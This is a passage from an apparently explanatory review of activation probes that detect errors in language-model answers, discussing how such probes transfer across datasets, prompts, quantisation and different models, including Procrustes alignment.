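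| Model | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.018 | +0.029 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.014 | +0.010 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −0.017 | +0.014 |

Badash and colleagues say their method matches the probe when training and test data come from the same dataset, though the probe is slightly ahead for every model. When the datasets differ, their method is slightly ahead. The published averages are differences between the two methods, so they don't show whether either was good enough to use after the transfer. The paper also doesn't include a probe with fewer dimensions, so the gain could come from comparing layers, having fewer inputs or using decision trees.

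A few absolute scores for Mistral suggest that transfer remains erratic. On TriviaQA, the method's AUPRC was 0.550 after training on TriviaQA itself, 0.584 after training on HotpotQA (another set of factual questions), and 0.712 after training on film reviews. It's unclear why training on film reviews should work best for trivia questions. The supervised detector ACT-ViT did better than the method in three of the four transfers where the paper compares them.

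The paper also claims large gains in the quality of the probabilities, measured by 1 minus their mean squared error. On different datasets, the gain over the probe was 0.210 for Llama and about 0.043 for each of the other models. These figures are difficult to interpret. In a related test, Badash and colleagues trained on Qwen3 14B at full precision and tested on a 4-bit version. Their method averaged 0.370 and the probe averaged 0.317. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.75, so either both methods did much worse than this uninformative guess, or the published numbers are errors rather than scores, in which case the probe was better.

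The same 4-bit test gave an average AUPRC of 0.820 for the layer comparison and 0.800 for the probe. This shows that a probe trained at full precision can still rank answers from a quantised model, which Aiersilan's experiments did not settle. Without full-precision scores for comparison, it isn't clear how much quantisation reduced accuracy.

These newer results mostly narrow Orgad and colleagues' warning rather than overturn it. Probes on whole activations still lose much of their accuracy when the task changes. But Srey and colleagues found that changing the dataset within one format can be fairly harmless, and that at least one very small signal still worked after a change of format in one model.

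### A new prompt

A different prompt can change the activations even when the questions stay the same. In the simplest case, the new prompt adds the same vector m to every activation, and a linear probe computes

w·(h + m) + b = (w·h + b) + w·m

If a new prompt adds the same vector m to every activation, a linear probe with weights w shifts every answer's score by w·m. The AUROC doesn't change, but the predicted probabilities do. If w·m = 2, an answer that had a 0.50 predicted chance of error now gets 0.88. Recalibrating on a few labelled answers would correct this. If only some users have the new prompt, their answers will rank as more doubtful than equally reliable answers from other users, and the AUROC over the mixture will fall. A prompt that changes the direction separating right from wrong answers does more damage, because subtracting a constant from the scores can't correct it.

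Srey and colleagues asked two models to answer directly, to give one sentence of reasoning first, or to reason at length. On multiple-choice questions, probes generally did worst with the single sentence, even though the models' answers were no less accurate. Long reasoning restored part of the probes' lost performance. The researchers appear to have trained and tested each probe under the same prompt, so their results show that the strength of the signal depends on the prompt, but not how well a probe trained under one prompt works under another.

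### A new model

Coordinates from two models are not comparable without alignment, even if the models behave identically. If a model normalises by the root mean square, as Llama does, rotating every activation and adjusting the weights that read or write activations to match can leave every output unchanged, because a rotation preserves lengths and angles. The rotated versions then have the same training loss, so the loss does not favour one over another.

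A probe depends on the version of the model it was fitted to. If wrong answers lie at (2, 0) and right ones at (−2, 0) in the original model, a probe with weights (1, 0) scores them 2 and −2. If the activations in a new version are rotated by 90 degrees, the wrong answers lie at (0, 2) and the right ones at (0, −2). The old probe then scores both as 0, even though they are as far apart as before.

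Two separately trained models differ by more than a rotation. PCA would undo an exact rotation, apart from the arbitrary sign of each coordinate. But the models may also have different values of d, and the third component in one may correspond to the fifth in the other, or to a mixture of several. Layer numbers don't correspond either. In Lee and colleagues' study, the best layer was between 12 and 14 for Llama and always 18 for Qwen.

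One way to align two models is to run the same texts through both. Let X and Y hold the k coordinates of each text in the first and second model, with one text per row and the means removed. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the rotation or reflection R that makes ‖XR − Y‖² as small as possible. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is USVᵀ, the solution is

R = UVᵀ

Aligning one model's representations with another's needs no correctness labels. But the alignment fits the directions with the most variance best, so it may match topic and style well but a weak correctness signal poorly. Even a perfect alignment would not make the two models err on the same questions, so a probe transferred from the first model to the second could detect questions that are hard for the first but easy for the second.

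Lee and colleagues list a Procrustes method with 100 PCA dimensions among their experiments, but it aligns datasets within one model, and they give no transfer result for it. Srey and colleagues avoid alignment by passing one model's claims through a second model and using a probe trained on the second model's own activations. Like Rathmayr and colleagues' observers, the second model receives the first model's text rather than its coordinates. The probe was competitive with signals from the first model, though results varied with the choice of second model.

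Scores built from lengths and angles need less alignment. Rotation doesn't change circular variance, so it can be computed on the same scale in any model. But a given value may not indicate the same risk of error in every model. Badash and colleagues found that their classifiers relied most on comparisons between neighbouring layers in Mistral, while comparisons between distant layers remained important in Qwen.
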